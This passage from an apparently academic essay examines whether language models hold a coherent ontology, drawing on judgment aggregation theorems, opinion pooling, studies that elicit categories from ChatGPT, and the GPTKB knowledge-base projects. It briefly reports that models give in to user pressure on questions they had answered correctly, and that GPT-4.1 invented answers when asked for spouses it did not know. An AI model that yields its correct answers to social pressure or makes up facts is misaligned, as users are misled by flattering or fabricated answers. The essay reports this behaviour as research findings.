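According to the theorem, no rule that satisfies all three always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

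The shadow authors can illustrate the proof. Authors 1 and 2 accept p, authors 1 and 3 accept q, and authors 2 and 3 accept that p and q are not both true. Each claim has two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity together require the group to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that p and q are both true, which implies p, a claim it has rejected.

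In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a similar result for questions with many possible answers, under somewhat different conditions. The result applies wherever three or more answers can be inconsistent together even though any smaller selection of them is consistent, as with accepting p, accepting q and rejecting r.

### What a group has to give up

Real groups do reach consistent positions, so they must drop one of the requirements. Majority views will be consistent in an odd-numbered group if the authors can stand in a row so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, who is consistent. The shadow authors can't form such a row. Author 1 would have to stand in the middle for p and q, but at one end for r, because only author 1 accepts r. It would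 be surprising if millions of people who write on the web could line up this way for every question about categories.

A group can also reach a consistent view by letting one member decide. A model that adopted a single author's ontology would be consistent in this way, but it would not combine the views of many authors.

A more popular method is to vote on some statements and deduce the rest. If the authors vote on p and q, they have to conclude that shadows are concrete, which two of the three deny. If they vote on p and r, they have to give up q. If they vote on q and r, they have to give up p. These three results match the views of authors 1, 2 and 3, so the choice of premises determines whose view is adopted. List and Pettit concede that nothing marks a statement as a premise, and that people often disagree about which ones to start from. Porello and Endriss find a clearer distinction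 in formal ontologies, between statements about how categories relate and statements about individual things, but it doesn't help here because p, q and r are all about categories.

Another rule picks the consistent position with the fewest disagreements, counted over all authors and statements. For the shadow authors, this rule produces a tie between the three authors' own positions. Each has four disagreements with the other two authors, and every other consistent position has more disagreements in total.

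The group could also stay silent about whatever it can't settle. List and Pettit cite a result that the accepted statements are always consistent if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the group, where k is the number of statements. For three statements that is more than two thirds, so the shadow authors would accept nothing. For a hundred statements it is more than 99 per cent. This option is probably the closest to what people mean by a shared ontology, which is whatever nearly everyone accepts, but it leaves out the disputed cases. The remaining options are to accept contradictions or to refuse to draw conclusions from accepted statements, and List and Pettit think both are too irrational to guide action.

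A large number of authors might also make the combined view consistent, if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. Dietrich and List show that the majority then becomes almost certain to be right on each question as the group grows, and true answers cannot contradict one another. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, because people talk to each other and share misleading evidence. Web authors also copy each other. The argument also requires a right answer to questions such as whether shadows are concrete, and some philosophers would deny that there is one.

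### Averaging probabilities

All of this concerns yes-or-no judgments. Degrees of confidence, which List and Pettit set aside, combine much better. If each statement has a probability of 1 for an author who accepts it and 0 for an author who rejects it, the averages are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for r.

These numbers are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. If p and q each have a probability of 2/3, the probability that both are true is at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Since r follows from p and q, its probability must also be at least 1/3, and it is exactly 1/3. A person could hold these probabilities by thinking that one of the three authors must be right and having no idea which. Averaging the coherent probabilities of any number of authors gives coherent probabilities, because the laws of probability only require certain probabilities to add up, and averaging preserves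 sums.

Averaging doesn't preserve products. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and each expert's GDP estimate equals the product of the other two. The average estimates of output per worker and number of workers are 103,000 euros and 30 million, which gives a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, but the average of the experts' GDP estimates is about 3,016 billion.

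Philosophers call the averaging of probabilities linear pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew survey linear pooling and its alternatives in *Opinion Pooling* (2025) and conclude that no method suits every purpose. Dietrich and List hold in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling can be justified as a procedure but not as a way to reach the truth. This does little to weaken the coherence claim, which is about what the training authors think, not whether they are right.

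So the authors' views can be combined coherently by averaging them, and the average resembles the target of training, with shares of text as the weights. But the average isn't an ontology in the ordinary sense, because it gives "shadows are concrete" a probability of 1/3 instead of stating whether they are. Three authors who are certain but disagree also produce the same average as three who are equally unsure.

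### How coherent probabilities produce contradictory answers

Suppose an ideal model has learned this mixture, and a user asks about p, q and r in separate conversations. At a temperature of zero, the model gives the most likely answer to each question, so it answers yes to p, yes to q and no to r. This reproduces the majority's contradiction every time.

At a temperature of 1, the model gives each of those answers with probability 2/3. The conversations are independent, so the probability of all three is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 30 per cent. No other combination of answers is contradictory.

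If the user asks all three questions in one conversation, the contradiction disappears, because the answers always fit some author. After a yes to p, authors 1 and 2 are equally likely. A yes to q then leaves only author 1, who accepts r, and a no leaves only author 2, who rejects r. The answers can still depend on the order of the questions, even at a temperature of zero. If the user starts with p, the most likely answer rules out author 3, but if the user starts with r, it rules out author 1.

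The contradictions between these conversations don't depend on a change of wording, unlike those in the virus example. Contradictions within one conversation are more informative, because an ideal model would produce them only if some authors contradicted themselves.

### Whether a token probability is a degree of belief

The figure of 2/3 is the share of the three authors who say that shadows are physical, and none of them has any doubts. So it doesn't show that the model has a coherent view that it holds with two-thirds confidence. A person who was two-thirds sure would say "probably", which the ideal model would never say because no author did.

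*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that people who read token probabilities as probabilities about the world confuse different things, one of which is how often people write something. Language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Frequencies in text would match those in the world only if people reported everything faithfully and in proportion, which they don't.

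How likely each answer is and which answer is best to give are separate questions. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to guess as many tosses correctly as possible should say heads every time, even though they can't be certain of it. Wagner and Abend point out that post-training rewards good answers, so it should push nearly all the probability onto the best guess. They think that much of what researchers describe as overconfidence in assistants is this effect.

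For shadows, this could make a coherent set of probabilities incoherent. If post-training rewarded the most common answer to each question separately, the probabilities of a yes would move from 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 towards 1, 1 and 0. It is incoherent to be certain that p and q are true and that r is false.

However, base models are often well calibrated, so their token probabilities behave rather like sensible degrees of confidence. An interpretationist, who judges beliefs by behaviour, may find that enough. This argument is less persuasive for questions about shadows or glaciers, which may have no right answer.

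Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state its probabilities in words or numbers. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, though better than those read off the tokens. Stated probabilities would at least allow a direct test of coherence. For example, if r follows from p and q, a model that gives p and q 90 per cent each must give r at least 80 per cent, so an answer of 30 per cent would be incoherent.

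Wagner and Abend also discuss a case where people disagree, the shape of the Earth. In a survey of American adults, 80 per cent said it was round, 10 per cent said it was flat and 10 per cent were unsure. A model that sampled from those answers would state in one conversation out of ten that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer an answer that describes the division of opinion. A model could likewise report in every conversation, without contradicting itself, that most authors call shadows physical and fewer call them concrete. But that would be a consistent view about what authors think, and it would leave open what shadows are.

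### How experts reach agreement

People who build ontologies have a more practical reason to doubt that a combined view is waiting in the texts, because they usually have to create the agreement themselves. Neuhaus and Hastings find this even in settled science. Their example is the word "cell", which sources define differently even though biologists can look at cells and nobody doubts that they exist. One dictionary's definition requires a nucleus, which bacteria lack. An older definition from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, includes the cell wall. The Cell Ontology's definition also covers cells in a laboratory dish. One of the two authors helped write another definition, which took a group of experts several hours of intense discussion, and some of them still thought it an unsatisfactory compromise.

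Unlike voting, such discussions can change the question. Neuhaus and Hastings recommend that a group stop using a disputed word, define each idea behind it in plain terms, and use labels such as x1 and x2 for these ideas until everyone agrees which ones matter. Perhaps author 1 uses "concrete" for things that exist in space and time, and authors 2 and 3 use it for things made of matter. All three might then agree that shadows exist in space and time but are not made of matter, which would end the dispute about r.

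Neuhaus and Hastings give two reasons why software can't replace this process. One is that experts will accept the result only if they take part. Similarly, people would not accept an AI system's prediction in place of a vote, even if the system could predict every election perfectly. This is a good reason to involve experts, but it is irrelevant to what a model has learned.

Their other reason is that the literature on a subject contains the experts' disagreements, so it has no single view to extract. In their later abstract on language models, Neuhaus and Hastings add that training teaches a model to navigate conflicting views, not to resolve them, which fits the mixture account.

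A model can't learn a consensus that its texts don't contain, but a capable model can surely write a consistent ontology of shadows if someone asks for one. To do so, it has to give up p or q, or else accept r, and the authors' views don't settle which. The result would be a new proposal, much like one from another expert, rather than a view the training authors already shared.

The argument is much weaker where people already agree. Neuhaus and Hastings themselves expect an ontology for chemistry to take less work than one of similar size for the social sciences, where theories are more diverse. Like Alexandru Todor, they also treat standards documents as an exception. When authors agree completely, a model can be coherent just by repeating its training text.

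The level of agreement needed for consistency depends on how many premises a conclusion needs. If more than 75 per cent of authors accept each of two premises, more than half must accept both, so the majority can't reject what follows from them. With ten premises, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. Broad agreement on each point guarantees consistency over short chains of reasoning, but it may be too little for a large ontology with long ones.

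Models might also help experts to agree. According to Neuhaus and Hastings, much of the mediator's work is asking naive questions, summarising the discussion and paraphrasing rival definitions, and they welcome tools that help build ontologies. Recent experiments have mostly had models deliberate with one another. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) gave groups of models tasks such as estimating quantities from images and forecasting sports results. Deliberation reduced the groups' errors more than combining independent answers did.

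Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, studied problems that, unlike those tasks, have no right answer, so a group has to find a position all its members can accept. Groups of models showed about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and discussion moved their views further apart, whereas it brings people's views closer together. Deciding what to count as a cell is probably more like these problems than like forecasting. Neither experiment tested a model as a mediator between human experts, which is the role that matters here. Even if models mediate well, the agreement would belong to the experts and would come after the model's training. A later model could learn it once the experts had published their ontology and enough other people were writing in its terms.

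## Building an ontology from a model's answers

Asking a model to write a consistent ontology would produce a new proposal, but it wouldn't show which categories the model uses when nobody has mentioned categories. To find those, Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT ordinary questions and inferred the categories from the wording of its answers. Researchers based mainly in Dresden later did something similar for facts, using a program to ask OpenAI's models millions of questions.

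### Treating the answers as a text

Köhler and Neuhaus define a text's ontology only by what the text entails, regardless of who or what produced it. This makes their project possible, because the definition still applies if the text is a transcript of several experts who disagree or the output of a program that understands nothing.

The text doesn't have to be consistent. No consistent ontology can agree with everything in a text that contradicts itself, so the method is to look for one that conflicts with as few of its sentences as possible. Suppose a transcript calls shadows concrete nine times and abstract once. The method would class them as concrete, because that conflicts with one sentence instead of nine. This is much like the voting rule that picks the position with the fewest disagreements, and it can also end in a tie. It produces a tidy hierarchy from almost any text, so getting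 one is no evidence that the model's answers were consistent.

Read literally, the definition would commit any transcript containing a contradiction to the existence of every kind of thing, including unicorns, because in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement. One fix would be to count only what follows from consistent parts of the text. In practice, Köhler and Neuhaus avoided the problem by looking for recurring categories.

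### Why they didn't ask for the categories

Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT directly which general categories it uses to organise its knowledge, and it gave categories from the philosophical literature. Small changes to the question produced different lists, and the categories listed didn't necessarily match those in ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

The mixture account predicts this, since a word like "ontological" is strong evidence that a philosopher is writing. If a user asks about tropes (single instances of a property, such as the redness of one particular apple), the answer will assume that tropes exist. ChatGPT will also give a Platonic or an Aristotelian account of change on request.

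Asking for definitions didn't work much better. ChatGPT defined physical entities as those with a tangible, material existence, and abstract entities as those without one. By these definitions, everything is either physical or abstract, and nothing is both. Yet it also gave national flags as an example of something that is both, and in some conversations it said shadows lack a tangible existence but are not abstract.

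In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. But models that had defined a concept correctly still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

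People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so exams can rely on definitions. Results from Mancoridis and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to define a concept is poor evidence that it can apply it, at least for models of that period. When the researchers asked models to judge their own examples, GPT-4o often contradicted itself, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely did.

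Models also describe their own behaviour badly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour better, with a score of 0.35. The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems behave rather than a model of themselves. It didn't test ontological categories, but ChatGPT's list of textbook categories looks like the same kind of generic answer.

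People have a milder version of this problem. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which people learned from examples which objects counted as "wudsy", an invented word. Their descriptions of the rule were usually much less specific than the rule they seemed to be following. The paper tests GPT-4 by asking it for its rule, applying that rule to the same objects, and checking whether the results match GPT-4's own classifications. The same test would work for ontological categories.

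For these reasons, Köhler and Neuhaus mostly asked ChatGPT to compare and classify things. For example, they asked what a pen and a bird have in common, or how a monkey differs from a hammer. They used the categories from one answer in the next question, asking, for instance, whether shadows are inanimate objects. They asked similar questions in several forms, kept only the categories that ChatGPT used consistently, and published the main transcripts.

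### The hierarchy

The upper part of the hierarchy looks like this:

- Entity
  - Concrete entity
    - Object: natural (living or non-living) or artificial
    - Occurrence: includes actions and phenomena
  - Abstract entity
    - Concept, value, process or characteristic
  - Feature, which can be concrete or abstract

Concrete entities exist physically, and people can perceive or measure them. They include objects, such as a stone, and occurrences, such as a bird's flight past a window. Abstract entities have no physical form. ChatGPT's names for these two groups varied between conversations, but Köhler and Neuhaus found that the division stayed roughly the same.

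Much of this ontology is traditional. Philosophers have separated living from non-living things since Aristotle, and Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) also has objects that take part in occurrences and have qualities and functions. But BFO has no category for abstract entities, while ChatGPT's main division is between abstract and concrete entities. Köhler and Neuhaus think the differences are too large for a simple translation between the two. Adding ChatGPT's answers to a BFO-based ontology without steering the prompts towards BFO would produce an incoherent mixture.

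Some of the placements are strange. The ontology classifies actions as concrete but processes as abstract, even though processes consist of actions. A kickflip is therefore concrete, while the skateboard ride it belongs to is an abstract process that the individual actions "manifest". Hardly anyone would say that a skateboard ride has no physical existence. People often use "process" for a general pattern, as textbooks do when they describe photosynthesis, and the model may have applied this sense to individual rides.

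The line between features and characteristics is also hard to draw. The roundness of one apple is a feature, while the roundness of apples in general is a characteristic. But one man's dark humour also counts as a characteristic, because it is typical of how he behaves. Köhler and Neuhaus assembled this scheme from separate conversations, and it seems unlikely that any author in the training data ever drew up the same one.

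### Time, parts and the past

Köhler and Neuhaus then used a published survey of top-level ontologies as a checklist of philosophical positions, including positions on how objects last through time. Endurantists say that the whole object is present at every moment of its existence. Perdurantists say that an object extends through time as a road extends through space, so only part of it is present at any moment. ChatGPT reliably distinguished objects from occurrences, and a person from that person's life, so they class it as endurantist.

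In everyday English, perdurantists also talk about people and their lives as if they were different things. ChatGPT's answers show that it makes this distinction, but they are only weak evidence about how it would explain persistence.

Another question on the checklist is whether any two things together make up a third. ChatGPT answered that when a duck sits on a table, no object is the sum of the two. When asked directly, it said there might be a conceptual construct, "duck/table", which would be abstract. This oddly implies that an abstract entity can have a duck as a part. ChatGPT also treated a bouquet of LEGO flowers and the LEGO set as two objects with interconnected parts. If a brick fell off, the set would be incomplete but the bouquet would still be intact.

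ChatGPT was less committed to the existence of possible worlds than the parrot was. ChatGPT described them as hypothetical and as a subject philosophers discuss, so Köhler and Neuhaus left them out of the ontology.

ChatGPT's answers about the past were less settled. Presentists hold that only present things exist, and eternalists hold that past and future things exist too. ChatGPT said that dinosaurs existed in the past, but English requires the past tense there whatever the writer's view of time. Köhler and Neuhaus therefore asked about the actor Kirk Douglas, who died in 2020. ChatGPT agreed that he is the father of Michael Douglas. When asked whether it followed that Kirk Douglas exists, it first said yes, then said that he no longer exists physically but that his legacy lives on.

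### Ambiguous words and contradictory answers

The study's best-known failure concerns shadows. In one conversation, ChatGPT said a shadow is a concrete entity because it is an observable and tangible aspect of the physical world. In another, it answered the same question by saying that a shadow is not concrete in the way a physical object is, because it is an absence of light.

The two answers may use "entity" differently. If the word covers everything in the first answer and only physical objects in the second, both answers could be true. Köhler and Neuhaus reject this explanation as "semantic pareidolia", comparable to seeing faces in clouds. They attribute the difference between the answers purely to chance.

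But chance and ambiguity can both be involved. Chance may decide which answer appears, while each answer still uses the word in a recognisable sense. A photocopied word keeps its meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing, and a word in a model's output can likewise be ambiguous without the model intending anything by it.

Neuhaus's advice to groups of experts suggests a test in which a researcher drops the disputed word, "concrete", and asks ChatGPT about each idea behind it. The researcher could ask many times whether a shadow exists in space and time, and whether it is made of matter. If the answers stayed the same, the original conflict would have been about the word, but if they still varied, ChatGPT would be contradicting itself about shadows. Köhler and Neuhaus don't report such a test. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole conflict, because one answer calls a shadow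 tangible and the other says shadows are not tangible objects.

The other examples differ in how easily ambiguity can explain them:

- **Kirk Douglas** is an easy case. "Exists" can mean "exists at some time" or "exists now", and he exists only in the first sense.
- **Coins** are similar. ChatGPT called the same coin both concrete and abstract, where an ontologist would separate the metal disc from the value it represents.
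- **Flags** are harder, because both answers came in one session. ChatGPT gave national flags as an example of something with both physical and abstract characteristics, and later said that a national flag is physical and not abstract. A piece of cloth is physical and a design is abstract, so the word could have changed its meaning. But the second question also made ChatGPT choose between the two, which may have pushed it towards one answer.
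- **Litter** was sometimes an artifact and sometimes not. People make bottles but don't make them to be litter, so "artifact" could be the ambiguous word.
- **Glaciers** are the clearest contradiction. "Object" and "occurrence" were separate categories throughout, and it is hard to find a sense of "glacier" that would make both answers true.

Köhler and Neuhaus use the term "ontological overload" for cases where ChatGPT puts one thing into categories that ought to exclude each other. Ontologists avoid this by giving each sense of a word its own term, such as one for "cow" as a female animal and another for "cow" as any member of the species. A language model doesn't need separate terms, since it only has to use the word appropriately in each context.

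Ambiguity makes it much harder to build an ontology from the answers. It is weaker evidence against the coherence claim, because a person with consistent views can also use "exists" in two senses. So only some of these examples count clearly against a single consistent view.

In the hierarchy, shadows are a kind of phenomenon, and ChatGPT also varied on whether phenomena are concrete. Its answers about shadows may vary because its answers about the broader category do. If so, its answers about related things should tend to change together, which someone could test by also asking about rainbows and echoes.

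### A stable core, and what the questions could miss

The failures are more memorable than the main finding, which is that most answers did not change significantly when Köhler and Neuhaus rephrased the question. They describe a stable core of commitments that ChatGPT repeated in many conversations with few exceptions. They also say that the number of inconsistent cases is significant, but they don't count either group. A reader can't tell whether ChatGPT changed its answer one time in twenty or one time in three. (Later experiments on prompt wording do give rates.)

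The core of the hierarchy may also be less stable than it looks because of how the hierarchy was built. It includes only categories that ChatGPT used consistently, so the result had to be consistent to some degree. Within a conversation, earlier answers were part of the context and would have encouraged later ones to agree. On the other hand, the examples may exaggerate the failures, since shadows and glaciers are cases that a philosopher would choose because they are difficult. The study used only one model, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

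Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) tested more chatbots but asked even fewer questions. In *Ontologies in Design*, they put 14 questions, once each, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. They were looking for assumptions in the chatbots' answers, not trying to draw a hierarchy.

When the researchers asked "What is a human?", all four chatbots described a biological individual. GPT-4 and Bard added cultural or philosophical descriptions of the same individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views. The chatbots generally considered alternatives to their original answers only when asked, and none of them used a different idea of a human in its answers to the remaining questions.

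Haghighi and colleagues also put something close to the coherence claim to the chatbots by asking what ontological stance a person would form after memorising all of the training text. GPT-3.5 answered that such a person would develop their own understanding, and GPT-4 predicted a complex and comprehensive one. Copilot said the person would still lack a complete or objective view. When asked which stances this person might hold, none of the chatbots mentioned a non-Western philosophy, and three offered Western positions such as dualism and idealism. When the researchers then asked about views from outside the West, GPT-3.5 listed Taoism by name but grouped African views into a single item, "African ontologies".

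Models report badly on themselves, so these answers are better evidence about which views appear by default than about the training text. They are poor evidence about the latter. Haghighi and colleagues conclude that a model's output can hide diversity in its training data. The chatbots could produce the alternatives on request, so they had presumably learned them from someone's writing, which fits the origin claim.

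It is less clear whether the study counts against the matching claim. Asking each question once would usually miss a view that appears in one answer out of ten. And if nearly everyone who defines "human" in English describes an individual, a model that matched its training authors would too. Haghighi and colleagues present their questions as a way to reveal assumptions, not as a systematic audit, and they don't compare the answers with the training text.

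### Questioning a model recursively

A researcher who picks the questions can only find what they thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, tried to avoid this by having the model's answers supply the next questions. Their method, GPTKB, stores each statement as a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). It works as follows:

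1. The program asks the model for everything it knows about one subject, in the form of triples. At least one triple has to say what kind of thing the subject is.
2. The program asks the model which of the objects in those triples are named things, such as people, places or films.
3. The program repeats the first step for each named thing that it hasn't asked about yet.

The program started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped it after ten steps, when it had collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million things from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 27 hours for $3,500.

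Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did the same with the larger GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. The run took 18 days, cost about $14,000 and produced 100 million triples covering 6.1 million things. The researchers checked samples of the triples from both models using web searches, with another language model as judge. They confirmed 31 per cent of the GPT-4o-mini triples and rated another 61 per cent plausible. For GPT-4.1, they confirmed about 75 per cent and found about 20 per cent false.

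The triples relevant to ontology are those that assign something to a kind. GPT-4o-mini used 103,000 different names for kinds. Many were duplicates or very specific, so the program merged rarer names into more common ones with similar meanings, which left 4,715. It then prompted the model for a general hierarchy and for a score of how general each kind was. It placed each kind, starting with the most general, by moving down the hierarchy and prompting the model at every level for where the kind belonged. A second model judged 64 per cent of the resulting links correct.

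The program would have built one hierarchy however much the original answers varied, just as the definition used by Köhler and Neuhaus gives one ontology for an inconsistent text. The hierarchy is therefore not evidence for the coherence claim. Asking the model the same questions repeatedly is more useful, because it shows what the answers have in common before anyone tidies them.

### How far repeated runs agree

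Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 runs it gave about 21 triples, and in another 32 it gave about 38. Ten runs produced output that the program could not read, and the published counts do not explain the other six. The group of 52 runs contained 79 different triples, and the average overlap between runs was 0.67. Each triple appeared in about 14 runs on average. This suggests that some statements recur often while many others appear only occasionally. Some of the occasional ones are probably the same facts in different words, since the comparison counted only exact matches.

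The full database contains an accidental test of rephrasing, because the program did not identify "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and several similar names as names for one river. Its descriptions of the river overlapped a good deal in meaning, but they gave the length as 1,094 kilometres three times and 1,091 kilometres twice.

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested the method more thoroughly by limiting it to three small topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic at temperature zero. For Babylon, they also tried other starting points, languages, temperatures and models.

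They measured exact agreement by dividing the number of names that two runs share by the number of different names in both. For example, one run might return Hammurabi, Nebuchadnezzar and Marduk Temple, and another might return Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. They share one name out of four, so the score is 0.25. A separate measure also counts close matches in meaning, such as the two names for the temple. These are the average results for Babylon:

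| What changed between runs | Exact overlap | Names with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting point | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature (1 instead of 0) | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28% |

If two runs are the same size, an exact overlap of 0.33 means that about half the names in each also appear in the other. Agreement was slightly higher for names of kinds, with an overlap of 0.39 and close matches for 67 per cent.

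Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model has consistent knowledge but expresses it in different ways. Their figures suggest that wording explains only a small part of the difference between runs. Counting close matches raises the agreement from about 50 to 58 per cent. In one comparison, 1,060 names appeared only in the first of two runs, and just 152 of them had a close match in the second.

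Most of the variation seems to come from which subjects the program happened to query. The 20 missing names they examined were usually missing because the other run had never reached the subject that would have led to them. One run on Hammurabi gave 14 triples and another gave 40, including all 14. Runs like these differ in how many triples they produce but don't contradict each other, so they are much less of a problem for the coherence claim than the answers about glaciers.

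Agreement was higher for well-known things. The overlap rose from 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata, a large public database, to 0.51 for the quarter of names with the most entries there. This fits Farrell and colleagues' prediction that models would be most reliable about what is common in their training text.

Answers from different models matched nearly as well as answers from repeated runs of GPT-4.1-mini. This may be because the models learned from much of the same text, but the comparison probably overstates their agreement. It includes pairs of runs from the same model and leaves out three of the six models, which never finished. After four days, Llama 4 Scout had listed 440,000 names on the topic of ancient Babylon, including Iraq's modern central bank. Another model, Teuken, kept adding the syllable "mu" to a Babylonian king's name, and each longer version counted as a new name.

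Language made the largest difference. The Turkish run produced 412 names, and the Italian run had produced 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. Automatic translation accounts for some of the low overlap. But changing the language also gives more weight to different authors, so the mixture account would predict a large effect.

Giordano and Razniewski suggest keeping only what several runs agree on. When they kept only the names that appeared in every one of three runs and compared the results, close matches rose from 58 to 75 per cent. For their published databases, however, they kept any triple that appeared in at least three of ten runs, so two contradictory triples could both be included.

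They didn't vary the wording of the prompt, the change that most worried Köhler and Neuhaus. The runs also measure which things and statements come up, but a model could produce the same names every time and still classify them inconsistently.

### The classes in the finished database

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined the whole GPT-4.1 database in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. The largest class is "person", with about 1.06 million members, and "human" is a separate class with another 139,000. GPT-4.1 had used both words for the same kind of thing, and the merging step failed to join them. A program that used the database would treat persons and humans as different, though the split isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 distinguishes them as some philosophers do.

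When asked for a general hierarchy, GPT-4.1 produced top-level branches such as science, technology, engineering, mathematics, arts and humanities, along with stranger ones called "event", "food", "right" and "unknown". In a sample of 1,000 things from the database, 60 per cent fell under humanities and 24 per cent under arts, but only 0.2 per cent under science. Ghosh and colleagues take this to show that the model has a twofold worldview, organised around science but with mostly cultural content.

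A simpler explanation is that the program queries the model only about named things, so it collects films, songs and villages by the thousand but nothing on photosynthesis or friction. Such a database would contain little science whatever the model had learned. The branches look more like university departments than the categories Köhler and Neuhaus found. The models were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the top of a model's "ontology" depends heavily on whether someone asks for a hierarchy or infers one from ordinary answers.

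Some errors in the database come from ambiguous names. In the musical *Hamilton*, the character Alexander Hamilton is married to Eliza Hamilton. When the program later queried GPT-4.1 about Eliza Hamilton by name alone, the model described her as a real person. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family relations that link a fictional character to a real person. The database also uses the relation "children" inconsistently, with either a child's name or a number as its object.

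It can be hard to tell missing knowledge from inconsistency. For example, if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse, but only 16 per cent of the marriages in the database appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the spouse in 100 of the missing reverse entries. It gave the right spouse in 9 per cent of cases, gave no answer in 13 per cent and made up an answer in the rest. They conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric.

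That claim is stronger than the test supports. A missing statement doesn't contradict anything, and many people appear in training text only as the husband or wife of someone famous. GPT-4.1 might fail to name their spouses and still answer yes when asked whether marriage is always mutual. The invented spouses are a more serious problem, because most would conflict with what is already in the database.

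Ghosh and colleagues also compared the database with ChatGPT's answers about its own knowledge. When they asked how many people it knew, ChatGPT replied that it didn't "know" any individuals, although the database contains 1.2 million. It also said it probably knew more about Chinese than Canadian entities, but the database has over three times as many Canadian ones. The comparison is loose, since ChatGPT may not have been running GPT-4.1.

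In a third case, ChatGPT may have been right when it said that it would know of more men than women. Ghosh and colleagues mark this as false because the database records 1.16 women for every man. But the database gives a gender for only about 22 per cent of people, and GPT-4.1 may mention gender more often for women. Something like this happened in the GPT-4o-mini database, where Hu and colleagues found almost twice as many statements of female as of male gender, even though more of the first names were male.

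All of these methods work from a model's answers, which don't show how the model produced them. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) looked inside two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. While a model was processing "Amsterdam", they replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Australia". If that part held only the classification, the model should start calling Amsterdam a country but still place it in the Netherlands. Their best methods could change the classification but often disturbed other facts too. They conclude that the classifications are accessible inside the model, but that current methods can't cleanly separate them from what else it has learned about a thing.

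## How the wording of a prompt changes the answer

Köhler and Neuhaus don't say how often a minor change to a prompt reverses a model's answer. Other researchers have measured this, mostly with factual questions, and their figures depend heavily on what they changed in the prompt and how they scored the answers.

### What can differ between two conversations

Suppose a model calls a glacier an object in one conversation and an occurrence in another. Chance alone could explain this. The conversations may also have differed in other ways:

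- Wording: "Is a glacier an object?" or "Would you class a glacier as an object?"
- Formatting, such as capital letters, punctuation and blank lines
- The order of options: "an object or an occurrence" or "an occurrence or an object"
- Language
- What the user and the model had already written

Setting the temperature to zero removes the effect of chance but none of these other effects. (Hosted models still vary slightly at zero, which is presumably why Giordano and Razniewski's repeated runs differed.) ChatGPT runs at a temperature above zero, so its conflicting answers about glaciers don't show that the prompt mattered. A researcher can test whether the wording matters by asking each version of a question many times. The rewording has an effect if the model answers "object" every time to one version and four times in ten to the other, but not if it answers "object" seven times in ten to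 both.

Prompt sensitivity covers only changes in wording that keep the prompt's meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models on programming problems and included edits that ought to change the answer, such as swapping "max" for "min". It is harder to tell whether an edit changes the meaning when the question is about categories. "Is a shadow a thing?" and "Is a shadow an entity?" mean the same to most people, but perhaps not to a philosopher.

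Changing the order of options can make a model appear to change its view. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) cites a test of nine models that all strongly favoured the last option in a question. A model with that bias might call a glacier an occurrence or an object depending only on which word came last.

A user's apparent opinion can matter more than the wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) took questions that five models had answered correctly and added different kinds of pressure from the user, each worded in four ways. The rate at which the models gave in varied about twice as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind.

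### Measuring prompt sensitivity

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use a measure called ambiguity, which is the share of questions whose answer changes under at least one version of the prompt:

α = (1/n) Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ 1[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

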